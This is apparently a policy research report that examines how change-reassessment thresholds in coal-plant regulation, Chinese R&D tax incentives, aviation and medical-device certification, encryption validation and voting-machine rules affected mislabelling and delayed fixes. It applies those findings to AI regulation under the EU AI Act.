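Industry groups had predicted much worse. The National Coal Council said in 2000 that New Source Review, as EPA was enforcing it, could become the greatest barrier to making existing plants more efficient. Utilities often cited Detroit Edison, which proposed in 2000 to replace failing turbine blades with a more reliable design that would have saved fuel. EPA ruled that the project would be a major modification. The company avoided the stricter standards by agreeing to limit the plant's output to its previous level, which critics said reduced the benefits of the new blades.

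The Detroit Edison case shows that the threshold could hinder a useful upgrade, but Bushnell and Wolfram's results suggest that such cases did not make the vulnerable plants noticeably less efficient as a group. Bushnell and Wolfram could still have missed a slow effect, because plants wear out over many years and a few years of lower investment may not change how much fuel they burn.

### How plants reacted to the threat of a lawsuit

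Keohane and colleagues asked what plants did when their owners expected EPA to sue but did not yet know which plants it would choose. They first used the histories of 249 coal plants with at least one unit from before 1971 to estimate each plant's risk of a lawsuit. EPA was more likely to sue plants that were older, had sharply increased their emissions, had received large investments or belonged to a large company. The predictions were far from exact, and capturing 90 per cent of the plants that EPA sued meant including 49 that it did not sue.

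They then followed monthly sulphur dioxide emissions from 1996 to 2000 at the oldest and dirtiest plants, and compared each plant's emissions before October 1998 with those in the months when it faced the threat of a lawsuit. A plant whose risk of being sued was one standard deviation (about 28 percentage points) higher cut its emissions by around 10 per cent. The median plant's risk was only 7 per cent, so the typical cut was small. After EPA sued a plant, its emissions were about 18 per cent lower than before the threat began.

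Keohane and colleagues checked whether something else had caused the fall by repeating the analysis as if the threat had come in 1997, and then as if it had covered 1998 alone. They found no significant effect in either case. They also found that cutting emissions at the last minute made a plant less likely to face a lawsuit. However, when they estimated emissions and lawsuits together on a larger sample, a lawsuit had no significant effect on emissions. They advise caution about that result because many of the added plants came under a new pollution programme in 2000.

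Keohane and colleagues measured changes in emissions and did not test whether owners cancelled or postponed modifications. Plants at higher risk of being sued switched to coal with less sulphur and probably also generated less electricity. Neither step undid the old projects over which EPA was suing, but both reduced sulphur dioxide emissions, which EPA was watching. Monitors in the smokestacks measured the sulphur dioxide, so the reduction was real.

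These falls in emissions seem to conflict with Bushnell and Wolfram's finding of no discernible effect. The samples may explain part of the difference. Keohane and colleagues studied about 100 plants that had been under the same sulphur trading rules since 1995, while the early version of Bushnell and Wolfram's study covered 329 plants under several sets of rules. Keohane and colleagues also ranked plants by their risk of a lawsuit, whereas Bushnell and Wolfram separated them only by whether they had scrubbers. Averaging over a larger group could hide a reaction among the plants most at risk.

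Later research found larger benefits from the lawsuits. In *The Effectiveness of Litigation as a Policy Instrument*, Krumholz (2019) studied the resulting settlements, which put a third of the American coal fleet under court-approved agreements, and found that they caused large decreases in pollution. The enforcement drive that reduced investment at vulnerable plants therefore also made many plants cleaner, a benefit that a study of investment alone would miss.

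None of these studies directly measured how often utilities disguised major modifications as maintenance. Keohane and colleagues included maintenance spending in their model partly because utilities might have reported investment as maintenance to escape attention, but maintenance spending did not predict whom EPA sued. If owners had responded to the enforcement drive by moving upgrades into their maintenance budgets, maintenance spending should have risen as investment fell, but Bushnell and Wolfram's draft reports little evidence that it changed. However, a utility can record a project as capital investment and still tell EPA that the work was routine, in which case its accounts would not reveal the relabelling.

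### Relabelling in Chinese tax records

Tax records from China come much closer to measuring relabelling directly. The InnoCom programme gives companies a lower tax rate if they spend a large enough share of their sales on research and development (R&D) and meet other conditions, such as employing enough graduates. The threshold was 5 per cent of sales for every company until 2008, when the government changed it to 6 per cent for small companies, 4 per cent for medium ones and 3 per cent for large ones. Qualifying companies paid 15 per cent tax instead of the standard rate of 33 per cent before 2008 and 25 per cent afterwards.

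Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, analysed the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Companies clustered at the threshold for their own size and not at those for other sizes. Large foreign-owned companies already had low taxes before 2008 and did not cluster, but they began to cluster at 3 per cent after losing that advantage. Theory predicts this pattern when a regulator moves a threshold or changes the consequences of crossing it.

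Clustering alone does not show whether companies did more research or only reported more. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues used the fact that Chinese accounting counts R&D as part of administrative expenses, alongside items such as office equipment and business travel. If a company relabels travel costs as research, its reported R&D goes up and its other administrative costs go down by the same amount. Those other costs fell abruptly at the thresholds. In large companies the drop was 0.8 per cent of sales, or about a quarter of the R&D spending they needed to qualify. Companies showed no such drop at the thresholds for other size groups, and no sign of manipulating their sales figures or other expenses.

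The drop does not measure relabelling precisely, because companies that choose to join the programme differ from those that do not. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which a company can spend more on research, relabel other costs as R&D, or do both, and fitted it to data for large companies. They estimate that relabelling accounted for 24.2 per cent of reported R&D on average, ranging from 4.3 per cent for companies at the tenth percentile to 42.3 per cent at the ninetieth.

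The 24.2 per cent is a share of all reported research, including research that the companies would have done anyway. Relabelling made up a much larger share of the increase. If a large company reports research spending of exactly 3 per cent of sales, about 2.27 percentage points of that are real at the average rate of relabelling. In the model, the median participating company increased its real research by 16.4 per cent, so this company would have spent about 1.95 per cent of sales without the tax cut. Its reported research then rose by 1.05 percentage points, of which 0.32 were real. On these figures, which mix an average with a median, roughly two-thirds of the increase came from relabelling.

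Some of the drop in administrative costs could be innocent, for instance if companies began recording research they had previously overlooked. To test this, Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the drop was real, and their other main estimates barely changed.

In the model, overstating research slightly cost companies little, but the cost rose quickly with the size of the exaggeration. Companies relabelled more if they found real research difficult or stood to gain more. With the threshold at 6 per cent, cutting the preferential tax rate from 21 to 10 per cent raised the relabelled share by almost ten percentage points. This supports the earlier prediction that cheaper reassessment would reduce mislabelling.

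### How far the results apply to AI

The owner of an old coal plant could avoid standards that the plant had never met and that might cost hundreds of millions of dollars to meet. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) still treats this difference between old and new equipment as the main source of bias in New Source Review. An AI system that has passed a conformity assessment already meets the requirements that a new assessment would check. Its provider risks a delay and some paperwork but usually not an expensive rebuild, so the reassessment threshold should deter changes less than New Source Review did.

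The AI Act does contain a similar exemption, though. Under Article 111(2), most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. The provider of an old hiring tool could then face the full cost of compliance because of one update, much like the owner of an old coal plant. If New Source Review is a good guide, the rules will deter updates most among these older systems.

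Plant overhauls also differ from safety patches in purpose and speed. Many of the disputed projects kept dirty plants running for longer, so part of the investment that New Source Review deterred would have increased pollution. Deterring a safety patch is more clearly harmful. An overhaul can often wait a year, but a delay of a few weeks may matter a great deal when attackers are already using a flaw. Bushnell and Wolfram could not have detected delays that short because they measured spending over several years. Their results make deterrence plausible for AI but do not provide an estimate of how long a patch would be delayed.

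The Chinese companies exaggerated to cross a threshold and get a tax cut, whereas an AI developer would understate a change to stay below a threshold and avoid reassessment. The companies had to apply for the tax cut and undergo a special audit, so the government knew whom to check. Chen and colleagues found that a sharp threshold can work better than an ordinary tax credit when relabelling is common, because inspectors can concentrate on fewer companies. A developer that mislabels a change does not apply for anything, so the regulator would have to search all the updates that developers call minor. False labels may therefore be harder to find than in China, and the figure of 24.2 per cent is a poor guide to how common they would be.

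The argument over routine maintenance probably transfers best to AI, because "substantial modification" is about as vague as "major modification" was. The choice between hourly and annual emissions also has a close parallel. An update might leave a chatbot's rate of dangerous answers unchanged but make it so much cheaper that people use it ten times as often, and the total number of dangerous answers would then be ten times higher. A regulator that does not decide in advance whether to measure the rate or the total may end up in the same dispute that EPA had with Duke.

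EPA could sue over projects from the 1980s because the plants were still standing and the utilities had records of the work. AI developers retire models much sooner than utilities retire plants, sometimes at two months' notice. Chen and colleagues could detect relabelling because the tax records contained both companies' reported research spending and the expense categories from which they had shifted costs. A regulator running a similar test on AI updates would need the developer's label for every change, including minor ones, and a working copy of every version of the model, including retired ones.

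## Case records of significant changes described as minor

Investigators have occasionally recovered both a firm's description of a change and good evidence of what the change did. Three such cases come from aviation and medical devices, where manufacturers, like AI developers, are the first to decide how significant their own changes are. Boeing presented a new flight-control function on the 737 MAX as an addition to an old one. Guidant told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its repair of a dangerous short circuit in a defibrillator did not affect safety. Olympus sold a redesigned medical scope without asking the FDA to clear it. Of the three, only Guidant was convicted for what it told the regulator about the change.

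### Boeing's 737 MAX

In 2011 Boeing decided to put larger engines on its existing 737 because it thought it had no time to design a new aircraft to compete with Airbus. The new engines sat further forward and higher, which changed how the plane handled with its nose up. In one required test manoeuvre, the control column went slack where the rules required smooth resistance. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, then settled on software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS was therefore partly a fix to make the plane comply with a safety rule.

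The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. The committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, but the report quotes extensively from Boeing's records.

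The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the MAX by amending the certificate of the 737, a design from 1967. Describing MCAS as a new function could lead the FAA to require an "issue paper", a document that sets out a certification problem and how to resolve it. It could also increase the training that existing 737 pilots needed. The FAA has five levels of such training, from reading a bulletin (Level A) to practice in a full flight simulator or an aircraft (Level E). Boeing wanted the MAX to need no more than Level B, which pilots can complete on a computer. On 4 May 2013 the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, sent senior colleagues a list of 14 open issues. One was keeping the training within 16 hours at Level B, and the entry for that issue included a side effect of adding MCAS as a concern.

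Later that month a group of employees met to discuss the name. An entry in Boeing's compliance database contained a complaint that every new "buzzword" cost the company and the airlines money through changed manuals and training, and a suggestion to cover MCAS under "revised speed trim". Speed trim was an existing function that also moved the stabiliser automatically. The minutes, sent on 7 June, recorded a concern that emphasising a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". The group decided to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim and to keep calling it MCAS internally. A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to do certification work for it agreed to the plan.

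Boeing denies that this was concealment. In September 2020 its lawyers told the committee that employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name and had called it "new". MCAS is part of the speed trim system, so the description was also technically correct, and no senior official attended the 2013 meeting. However, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing's early briefings had presented MCAS as a modification of speed trim that would activate only in limited conditions, and that the FAA therefore gave it no special attention.

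The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, thought Boeing should have highlighted MCAS as novel. An earlier MCAS on a Boeing tanker worked differently, and the MAX version used the stabiliser for a new purpose, to change how the control column felt. The panel believed that FAA staff would probably have required an issue paper if they had known the details. That paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise and lower the nose.

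On 30 March 2016 Boeing's programme leaders approved a redesign of MCAS, and within hours Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. Boeing still described the system as operating only "WAY outside" normal flight, and the FAA agreed to the removal.

Only some people at Boeing knew of the danger. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency, according to a passage of its report that AirInsight quotes. Teal approved the design without knowing that MCAS relied on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly.

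Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases a faulty sensor caused MCAS to keep pushing the nose down. Boeing's first bulletin to pilots after the Lion Air crash did not mention MCAS, and the company explained the system only after airlines asked for more information. The 2013 minutes became public through the House investigation, which collected about 600,000 pages of records.

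The Justice Department charged Boeing in 2021 with defrauding the government by misleading the FAA about MCAS, but agreed not to prosecute if the company paid a settlement and improved its compliance. According to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026), prosecutors decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken this agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal.

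In May 2025 the department offered to drop the charge in return for about $1.1 billion. Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) lists a $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million for the victims' families and $455 million for Boeing to spend on its own compliance, safety and quality programmes. O'Connor thought the deal failed to secure "the necessary accountability", but he dismissed the case that November because he believed he had no power to refuse. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on 31 March 2026. In May it declined to rehear the families' appeals (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

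Boeing has therefore not been convicted, although it earlier agreed to plead guilty. The charge also seems to concern conduct after the 2013 meeting. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, dates the lies to about 2016 to 2019 and argues that if Boeing had been honest with the FAA, pilots would have received training that would have prevented both crashes. The 2013 minutes are good evidence of motive because they show that employees chose the description partly to avoid extra scrutiny and training, but they do not show that those employees knew MCAS was dangerous.

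### Guidant's defibrillator

An implantable defibrillator monitors the heart and gives it an electric shock if its rhythm becomes deadly. In 2002 Guidant learned that its Ventak Prizm 2 model could short-circuit and stop working, and in November it changed the design to correct the flaw. The following August it told the FDA that the change did not affect the device's safety or effectiveness, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *US v. Guidant LLC*. This mattered because a manufacturer of such a device needs the FDA's approval before making a change that affects safety or effectiveness, but may make other changes first and report them later.

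The mislabelled change in this case was a safety fix. The false description did not delay the fix, because Guidant had repaired the design nine months before it described the change. This matches the theoretical prediction that a firm that can safely call a fix minor has no reason to hold it back. The people who suffered were patients who already had older units implanted. Guidant did not issue a safety advisory about the Prizm 2 until June 2005, two years and seven months after correcting the design. The FDA put the resulting recall in its most serious class, for devices with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.

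Guidant handled a similar flaw in its Contak Renewal models in much the same way. In March 2005 it sent doctors a "Product Update" by overnight delivery. Prosecutors said this was really a correction meant to reduce the danger from short circuits. Guidant did not report it to the FDA within ten days, as the law required. It also told the FDA that design changes to the Renewal were meant "to improve process throughout" and did not address flaws that threatened patients, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Sentenced for Failure to Report Defibrillator Safety Problems*. Meanwhile, sales representatives told doctors that "nothing was broken".

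Prosecutors charged Guidant in February 2010 with making a false report about the Prizm 2 and failing to report the Renewal correction. Both offences were misdemeanours, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Guidant LLC* (2010). MPR News' *Judge weighs concerns with Guidant plea* (2010) reports that a company vice president, Larry Knopf, pleaded guilty on Guidant's behalf that April. Lawyers for patients objected to the plea agreement, and the judge rejected it three weeks later. In January 2011 he imposed a fine and forfeiture totalling $296 million, about what the agreement had proposed, and three years of probation with unannounced inspections of Guidant's records.

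The penalty was almost 300 times California's maximum for a single violation of its AI law, but it came more than seven years after the false report. By then prosecutors had linked 13 deaths to failures of the three models, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World. Some of those people might have died even if Guidant had described its changes honestly.

It is harder to say how far the approval requirement caused the false report. If Guidant had declared the repair, it might have faced a review, but it would also have had to reveal that devices already implanted in patients could fail. A faster review would have removed only the first reason to mislabel the repair. An AI developer that hosts its own model can replace a flawed version for every user at once. If it has released the weights, or lets customers stay on an older version, it may have Guidant's second reason to describe a repair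 as routine, because the flawed version could still be in use.

### Olympus's duodenoscope

A duodenoscope is a flexible tube that doctors pass through the mouth into the top of the small intestine. A small lever at its tip, called the elevator, steers instruments, and a cable runs to it through a narrow channel. Olympus sealed this channel in its TJF-Q180V model.

Manufacturers of such scopes must apply for a new FDA clearance, known as a 510(k), before selling a device with a change that "could significantly affect" its safety or effectiveness. They decide for themselves whether a change meets that test. If they decide it does not, they record their reasons and generally send the FDA nothing. Olympus judged that the new model needed no new clearance and put it on the market.

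The FDA disagreed. In March 2014 it told Olympus to apply for clearance of the closed-channel model, which the agency had never cleared, according to Infection Control Today. *Olympus Wins FDA Clearance for Modified Duodenoscope* (Ciprian, 2016) reports that on 15 January 2016 the FDA cleared a modified version with a tighter seal to reduce leaks into the channel. Olympus agreed to replace the elevator mechanism in scopes already in use at American hospitals, and the FDA announced annual inspections.

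The FDA's demand for an application shows that it read the threshold differently from Olympus, but Olympus may have made its original decision in good faith. Closing a channel to keep fluid out looks like a safety improvement, and whether it "could significantly affect" safety depends largely on how well the seal works. A repaired AI safeguard raises the same difficulty, because a developer confident in the repair will see little reason for a review.

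It also doesn't follow that an earlier review would have prevented infections. By 2016 several reports had linked duodenoscopes to the spread of antibiotic-resistant bacteria, and the FDA hoped the new seal would reduce patients' exposure. But these facts don't establish how many infections, if any, came from leaks past the old seal, or whether reviewers would have noticed the problem before the model went on sale.

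The case also gives some support to critics who worry about delay. Olympus's *TJF-Q180V Duodenoscope FAQs* lists the clearance number as K143153, which indicates that Olympus applied in 2014, so the review lasted more than a year. If Olympus had the tighter seal ready early in that period, hospitals waited many months for a useful repair. But the review made the scope safer if the FDA's questions led Olympus to develop the seal.

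### Who decided, and what a reviewer could see

| Case | Who classified the change | What the firm stood to gain | What the regulator could see | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, MCAS | Employees, with the agreement of a colleague authorised to act for the FAA | Less certification work and cheaper pilot training | The system's name and scattered details of its design | Settlement, with the charge dismissed |
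| Guidant, Prizm 2 | The company | No prior approval, and no alarm about devices already in patients | A false statement that the change did not affect safety | Guilty plea and conviction |
| Olympus, TJF-Q180V | The company | No review before sale | No application for the new model until 2014 | The FDA required an application and cleared a modified design |

In all three cases the regulator depended on the firm's account of the change, but the missing information differed. The FDA knew that Guidant had altered the Prizm 2 but not why. A duty to submit the engineering record that prompted each change might have exposed the short circuit, unless Guidant had falsified that record too. This duty would not have helped with Olympus, which had filed no application for the new model.

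The FAA had difficulty because Boeing had divided the information between several groups. After the Lion Air crash, the agency concluded in a draft review that an independent reviewer could not have understood the whole system from Boeing's safety assessment. An AI developer could similarly satisfy a duty to disclose by listing a new tool in one document and a relaxed filter in another, without explaining what the two changes together allow the model to do.

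Boeing employed the authorised representative who was supposed to provide an independent check. AI developers that assess their own high-risk systems will have even less separation between the people who make a change and the people who classify it, unless they create that separation themselves.

### Why the cases cannot show how common relabelling is

These cases left detailed records because somebody eventually investigated them. Three known cases imply about six in total if investigators uncover half of all serious mislabelling, and about 300 if they uncover one case in a hundred. The Boeing, Guidant and Olympus files don't indicate which estimate is closer to the truth. Calculating a rate of mislabelling would also require the number of changes that firms correctly called minor.

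The known cases probably overstate how much damage the average false label does. Boeing's minutes and Guidant's false report became public after people had died, and a company that mislabels a harmless change will rarely attract an investigation. Hindsight can also make an honest mistake look like deception, particularly when an email about costs turns up after an accident.

AI cases may be harder to discover than these. An air crash leaves wreckage and a flight recorder, and investigators routinely look for a cause. If an update makes a chatbot slightly more willing to help with fraud, the victims may never learn that a chatbot was involved. The lack of an AI case as well documented as Guidant's is therefore weak evidence that developers describe their changes honestly.

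A regulator could estimate the rate of mislabelling by auditing a random sample of the changes that firms had called minor, whether or not anyone had complained. If it examined 200 and found that 10 should have crossed the threshold, the true rate would probably be between about 3 and 9 per cent. The audit would also need to examine the engineers' reasons, since the rate alone would not distinguish a company like Guidant from one that misjudged a seal. Delays are easier to measure because security teams often record when they learned of a flaw and when they released the patch.

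## Surveys and field reports of delayed fixes

Companies rarely publish when they learned of a flaw and when they released the fix, so most of the evidence on delayed fixes comes from complaints, regulators' replies and industry surveys. Much of it concerns American medical devices, encryption software, American voting machines, and older medical devices in the EU. When a firm blames certification for a delay, the rule may have held up the fix, the firm may have misread the rule, or the firm may have had other reasons to wait.

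| Product | What a security fix needs | The complaint | What anyone has counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, US | The manufacturer's own testing, and usually no FDA review | The FDA must approve patches | Causes of 132 delayed patching tasks at two healthcare organisations |
| Encryption software for US agencies | A new validation, if the patched version is to have validated status | Validation takes about two years | Products in the queue, and how long some of them waited |
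| Voting machines, US | A laboratory's endorsement and written federal approval | Testing is too slow for new security threats | A limit of about 100 laboratory hours for minor software changes |
| Older medical devices, EU | No new certificate, unless the design changes significantly | The rules discourage improvements | Manufacturers that cut work on improvements, in trade association surveys |

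### Security patches for medical devices

Many medical devices run commercial software such as Windows, so they need security patches like office computers. People often explain missing patches by saying that the FDA has to approve them first. Indiana University calls it a myth that patching involves "onerous changes requiring FDA approval and paperwork". MedTech Intelligence's *Myth, fact* records a similar belief, that manufacturers must go back to the FDA for "re-certification".

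The FDA has repeatedly denied this. In a fact sheet, the FDA says that manufacturers can always update a device for cybersecurity, and that it does not typically need to review changes made solely for that purpose. Its 2016 guidance on devices already in use likewise classed most security fixes as "cybersecurity routine updates and patches", which manufacturers generally do not have to report.

Current law goes further. Since 2023, Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required manufacturers seeking permission to sell a new internet-connected device to have procedures for patching known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle and critical ones as soon as possible. For these devices, withholding a critical patch now carries more legal risk than releasing it.

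The words "typically" and "solely" leave some doubt, since a patch that also changed how a pump calculates doses might need a review. The belief is also partly true, because a manufacturer must validate every software change to its device, even one that fixes a flaw in another company's operating system. When Microsoft patches Windows, a hospital may have to wait while the device's manufacturer tests the patch, and it may well blame the FDA. The FDA does require that testing, but a careful manufacturer would do most of it anyway, because a faulty patch could stop a ventilator.

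The FDA's denials suggest that the belief was common enough to need an answer, but they do not show how many patches it delayed. The best measurements come from *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (2022), which examined 132 delayed patching tasks at two healthcare organisations over four years. The most prominent cause was poor coordination, and most delays occurred while the organisations were deploying the patches. An FDA review would take place before the manufacturer released the patch, so it cannot explain those delays. However, the study covered software patching in general and included only late patches, so it reveals little about how long manufacturers take to release a fix for a device.

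### Encryption software that loses its validated status

The cryptographic modules that US federal agencies use to encrypt their data must meet a standard called FIPS 140. An accredited laboratory tests each module, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then validates it. If the vendor later patches a flaw, the patched version may not yet be validated, even though the flawed version still is.

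Agencies also have a duty to patch. FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services for agencies, conceded in *Strengthening the Use of Cryptography to Secure Federal Cloud Systems* (2024) that providers may need to patch software faster than anyone can revalidate it. In a January 2025 policy, FedRAMP (2025) added that providers sometimes cannot both use validated modules and avoid known vulnerabilities, so their complaints about this conflict were accurate.

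SafeLogic, which sells encryption modules, describes in *FedRAMP 20x Makes Cryptography Compliance Process Easier* a supplier that fixes a critical flaw in a day and then faces up to two more years of validation. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* puts the full process at 18 to 30 months and more than $200,000, with a wait of nearly two years before NIST's review begins. Both accounts may have overstated how long validation takes.

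Public tracking data show shorter waits for at least some modules. *sec-certs* (2023) introduced a tool that regularly records the status of security certificates. Its *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Intel module shows a 250-day wait for review and at least 341 days in NIST's process altogether. An Amazon module that it also tracked waited 329 days for review and spent at least 377 days in the process. These times exclude the laboratory testing that comes first, and they do not show how long a small patch to a validated module would take. Two modules are also too few to establish an average.

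Waits were probably longer in earlier years. In February 2024, NIST began offering provisional validations because the queue was so long. Around that time, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*, only 19 modules had completed validation under the current version of the standard, which had opened for submissions in 2022. Lawlor (2025) estimated that the programme had about 15 staff for 236 modules in process, and reported a target of clearing the queue by mid-2026.

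NIST has nearly met that target. Its *Modules In Process List* for 30 November 2026 contains 181 modules, but only 13 of those it displays were waiting for a review to start, and nine of the 13 had joined that group since 28 October. The review itself still takes months. SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May 2026 (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*), and NIST was still resolving comments on it 195 days later.

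The wait for validation matters less under FedRAMP's January 2025 policy, because FedRAMP now generally prefers a patched module without validation to a validated one with a known flaw. If an update would remove a vulnerability, the cloud provider must install it promptly where feasible, whether or not NIST has validated it. Providers that install unvalidated updates must show that each new major version is submitted to NIST for validation within six months of release. Providers can still keep a flawed but validated version if other measures already control the risk.

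Coggill (2025), in *The role of FIPS 140-3 in the latest FedRAMP guidance*, wrote that FedRAMP's new policy relaxed restrictions that had "prevented organizations from applying critical security updates". This is fairly direct testimony, but Coggill was writing for the publisher of Ubuntu, which already supplied encryption updates in the way the new policy favours and so had a commercial reason to welcome the change.

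The current rule, FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026), treats validated modules and their updated versions alike. Even cloud services in the strictest class may run an updated version before NIST has validated it.

A provider can also lose validated status by doing nothing. On 21 September 2026, all certificates under the previous version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, became "historical". FedRAMP (2026) told providers whose replacement module was still awaiting validation that they could keep the old module or switch early, but should record an open vulnerability in either case, so keeping the old module no longer avoids one.

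Queue times show how long a provider would have waited if it had insisted on a validated patch, but not how many providers did so or how many patched first and accepted a gap in their paperwork.

### Voting machines

The federal Election Assistance Commission certifies American voting systems. Its programme is voluntary for manufacturers, according to the notice that established it (U.S. Election Assistance Commission, 2006). Most changes to a certified system count as modifications and need new testing and certification. The exception is a "de minimis" change, which must not materially alter the system's reliability, functionality, capability or operation. Even for such a change, the manufacturer needs an accredited laboratory's endorsement and the commission's written approval before making it.

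Until November 2019 the commission used this exception mainly for hardware, because software changes often required a new version of the system. Any change that needed laboratory testing also counted as a modification. A small security patch could therefore require recertification even if it had nothing to do with counting votes.

The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Software De Minimis Changes* (2019) extended the de minimis exception to software. To qualify, a change must update a discrete component, not affect vote counting or system accuracy, and not harm security or usability. A laboratory must also be able to review it in less than about 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of one person's work. The commission considered this necessary "to confront a rapidly evolving cybersecurity threat environment". The complaint that the rule slowed security fixes is more credible because the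 regulator itself gave this reason for relaxing it.

The notice does not give the time or cost of a full recertification, so the time saved is unknown. The 100 hours also exclude the manufacturer's preparation, the commission's decision and any state review. Iowa, for example, requires vendors to notify its examiners of any change to a certified system and to send them test reports and a laboratory's opinion on whether the change is de minimis (Iowa Legislature, 2025).

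Outdated operating systems present a larger problem, because replacing one may affect the whole machine and so fall outside the exception. Under the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *End-of-Life Certification Review and Recission Policy* (2026), the commission withdraws a certificate because of age only if the manufacturer has stopped supporting the system and no jurisdiction still uses it in federal elections. A county can therefore keep using a certified machine after its operating system stops receiving security updates, while the manufacturer needs approval to replace that operating system.

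The commission could remove this advantage by withdrawing certificates from outdated machines, but counties might then have nothing else to use. Free Speech For People's *Is a Key Federal Elections Panel Doing Trump's Bidding on Voting Machines?* reports that the commission has opened a formal review to consider the "potential decommissioning" of equipment that runs unsupported commercial software. The campaign group fears severe consequences for future elections.

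### Older medical devices in the EU

Since May 2021, new medical devices in the EU have had to meet the Medical Device Regulation. Devices with certificates under the older directives can stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their type, as long as the manufacturer makes no "significant" change to their design or intended purpose. Article 111(2) of the AI Act will protect older high-risk AI systems in a similar way, so this case may be the closest parallel of the four.

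A manufacturer that makes a significant change needs a certificate under the new regulation before it can sell the changed device. It will eventually need that certificate anyway to stay on the market, so the change only brings the expense forward. But in MedTech Europe's *IVDR & MDR Survey Results 2024* (2024), manufacturers reported that the assessment of a device's technical documentation took an average of 21.8 months. A manufacturer may prefer to save a useful improvement for the version it will certify anyway.

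This problem should not arise for most security fixes. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (2023) lists security updates, routine operating system updates and corrections that return a device to its original specification as non-significant, as long as they do not worsen the balance of benefit and risk. The same applies to corrective actions that a national authority has assessed and accepted. The manufacturer may still have to submit such a change to its notified body, the independent organisation that certifies its devices. The guidance does not bind courts.

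Some useful repairs count as significant changes. Moving a device from Windows 10 to Windows 11 is significant if the manufacturer has to modify the device's own software. So is a change to an algorithm that affects how the device works and may alter a patient's diagnosis or treatment. A more accurate diagnostic algorithm could therefore end a device's transitional status, unless an authority had accepted the change as a corrective action. This distinction would be hard to apply to chatbots, because most safety patches deliberately alter their answers and they rarely have a precise original specification to return to.

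Manufacturers have had years to learn about these exceptions. National authorities addressed corrective design changes in a list of answers in January 2018, and the coordination group published its first guidance in March 2020 (described in Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update*, 2020).

Many manufacturers report that they have cut back on improvements. In April and May 2024, MedTech Europe, the industry's European trade association, surveyed 138 makers of medical devices about how the new regulation had affected their development work. These companies accounted for about 35 to 40 per cent of the market by revenue, but the association's description of its methods gives no response rate.

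| Type of work | Large manufacturers: less / more | Smaller manufacturers: less / more |
|---|---|---|
| Improving devices certified under the old directives | 51% / 20% | 47% / 18% |
| Improving devices certified under the new regulation | 32% / 14% | 25% / 11% |
| Developing new devices | 48% / 19% | 54% / 13% |

The ban on significant changes applies only to devices in the first row. If it deterred improvements, manufacturers should have cut work on those devices more often than on devices with new certificates, and they did. The difference is 19 percentage points for large manufacturers and 22 for smaller ones. If the ban caused the whole difference, it led about one manufacturer in five to cut work on these devices. That is probably an overestimate, because manufacturers also have less reason to improve old products that they plan to replace.

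Work on new devices fell about as often as work on the oldest ones, although the ban does not affect new devices, so the general cost of the new regulation is a likelier explanation than the ban. MedTech Europe found that staff accounted for 90 per cent of manufacturers' first-year certification costs, and it suspects that companies moved people from development to paperwork.

The survey did not separate safety fixes from other improvements, such as new features. *Impact of EU Regulations MDR (2017/745) and IVDR (2017/746) on innovation* (2025), a survey conducted in the summer of 2025 by BVMed, MedicalMountains, SPECTARIS and VDGH, has the same limitation. It covers 245 manufacturers, most of them German, and 53 per cent reported fewer research and development projects because of the new regulations. The four associations give no response rate either, and they state that they wanted evidence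 "in support of a revision proposal". Companies with complaints were probably more likely to answer.

GÖG (2025), an Austrian public health institute working for the European Commission, provides an independent check on some of the industry's figures. It surveyed all 51 notified bodies, and all of them replied. MedTech Europe's *European Regulations on Medical Technologies* (2024), a set of slides for a meeting with officials, acknowledged a "significant difference" between the certification times that manufacturers and notified bodies report. The notified bodies' records cannot show how many fixes manufacturers postponed, because a manufacturer that drops a change never applies.

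### How much delay the rules explain

The rule for voting machines most clearly delays security fixes, because manufacturers need written approval even for a minor patch, but the size of the delay is unknown. Before January 2025, the rule for encryption software could have added a year or more for a provider that insisted on a validated version. Since then, cloud providers have usually been able to patch before validation, so a long wait now depends more on their own choices or their customers' demands.

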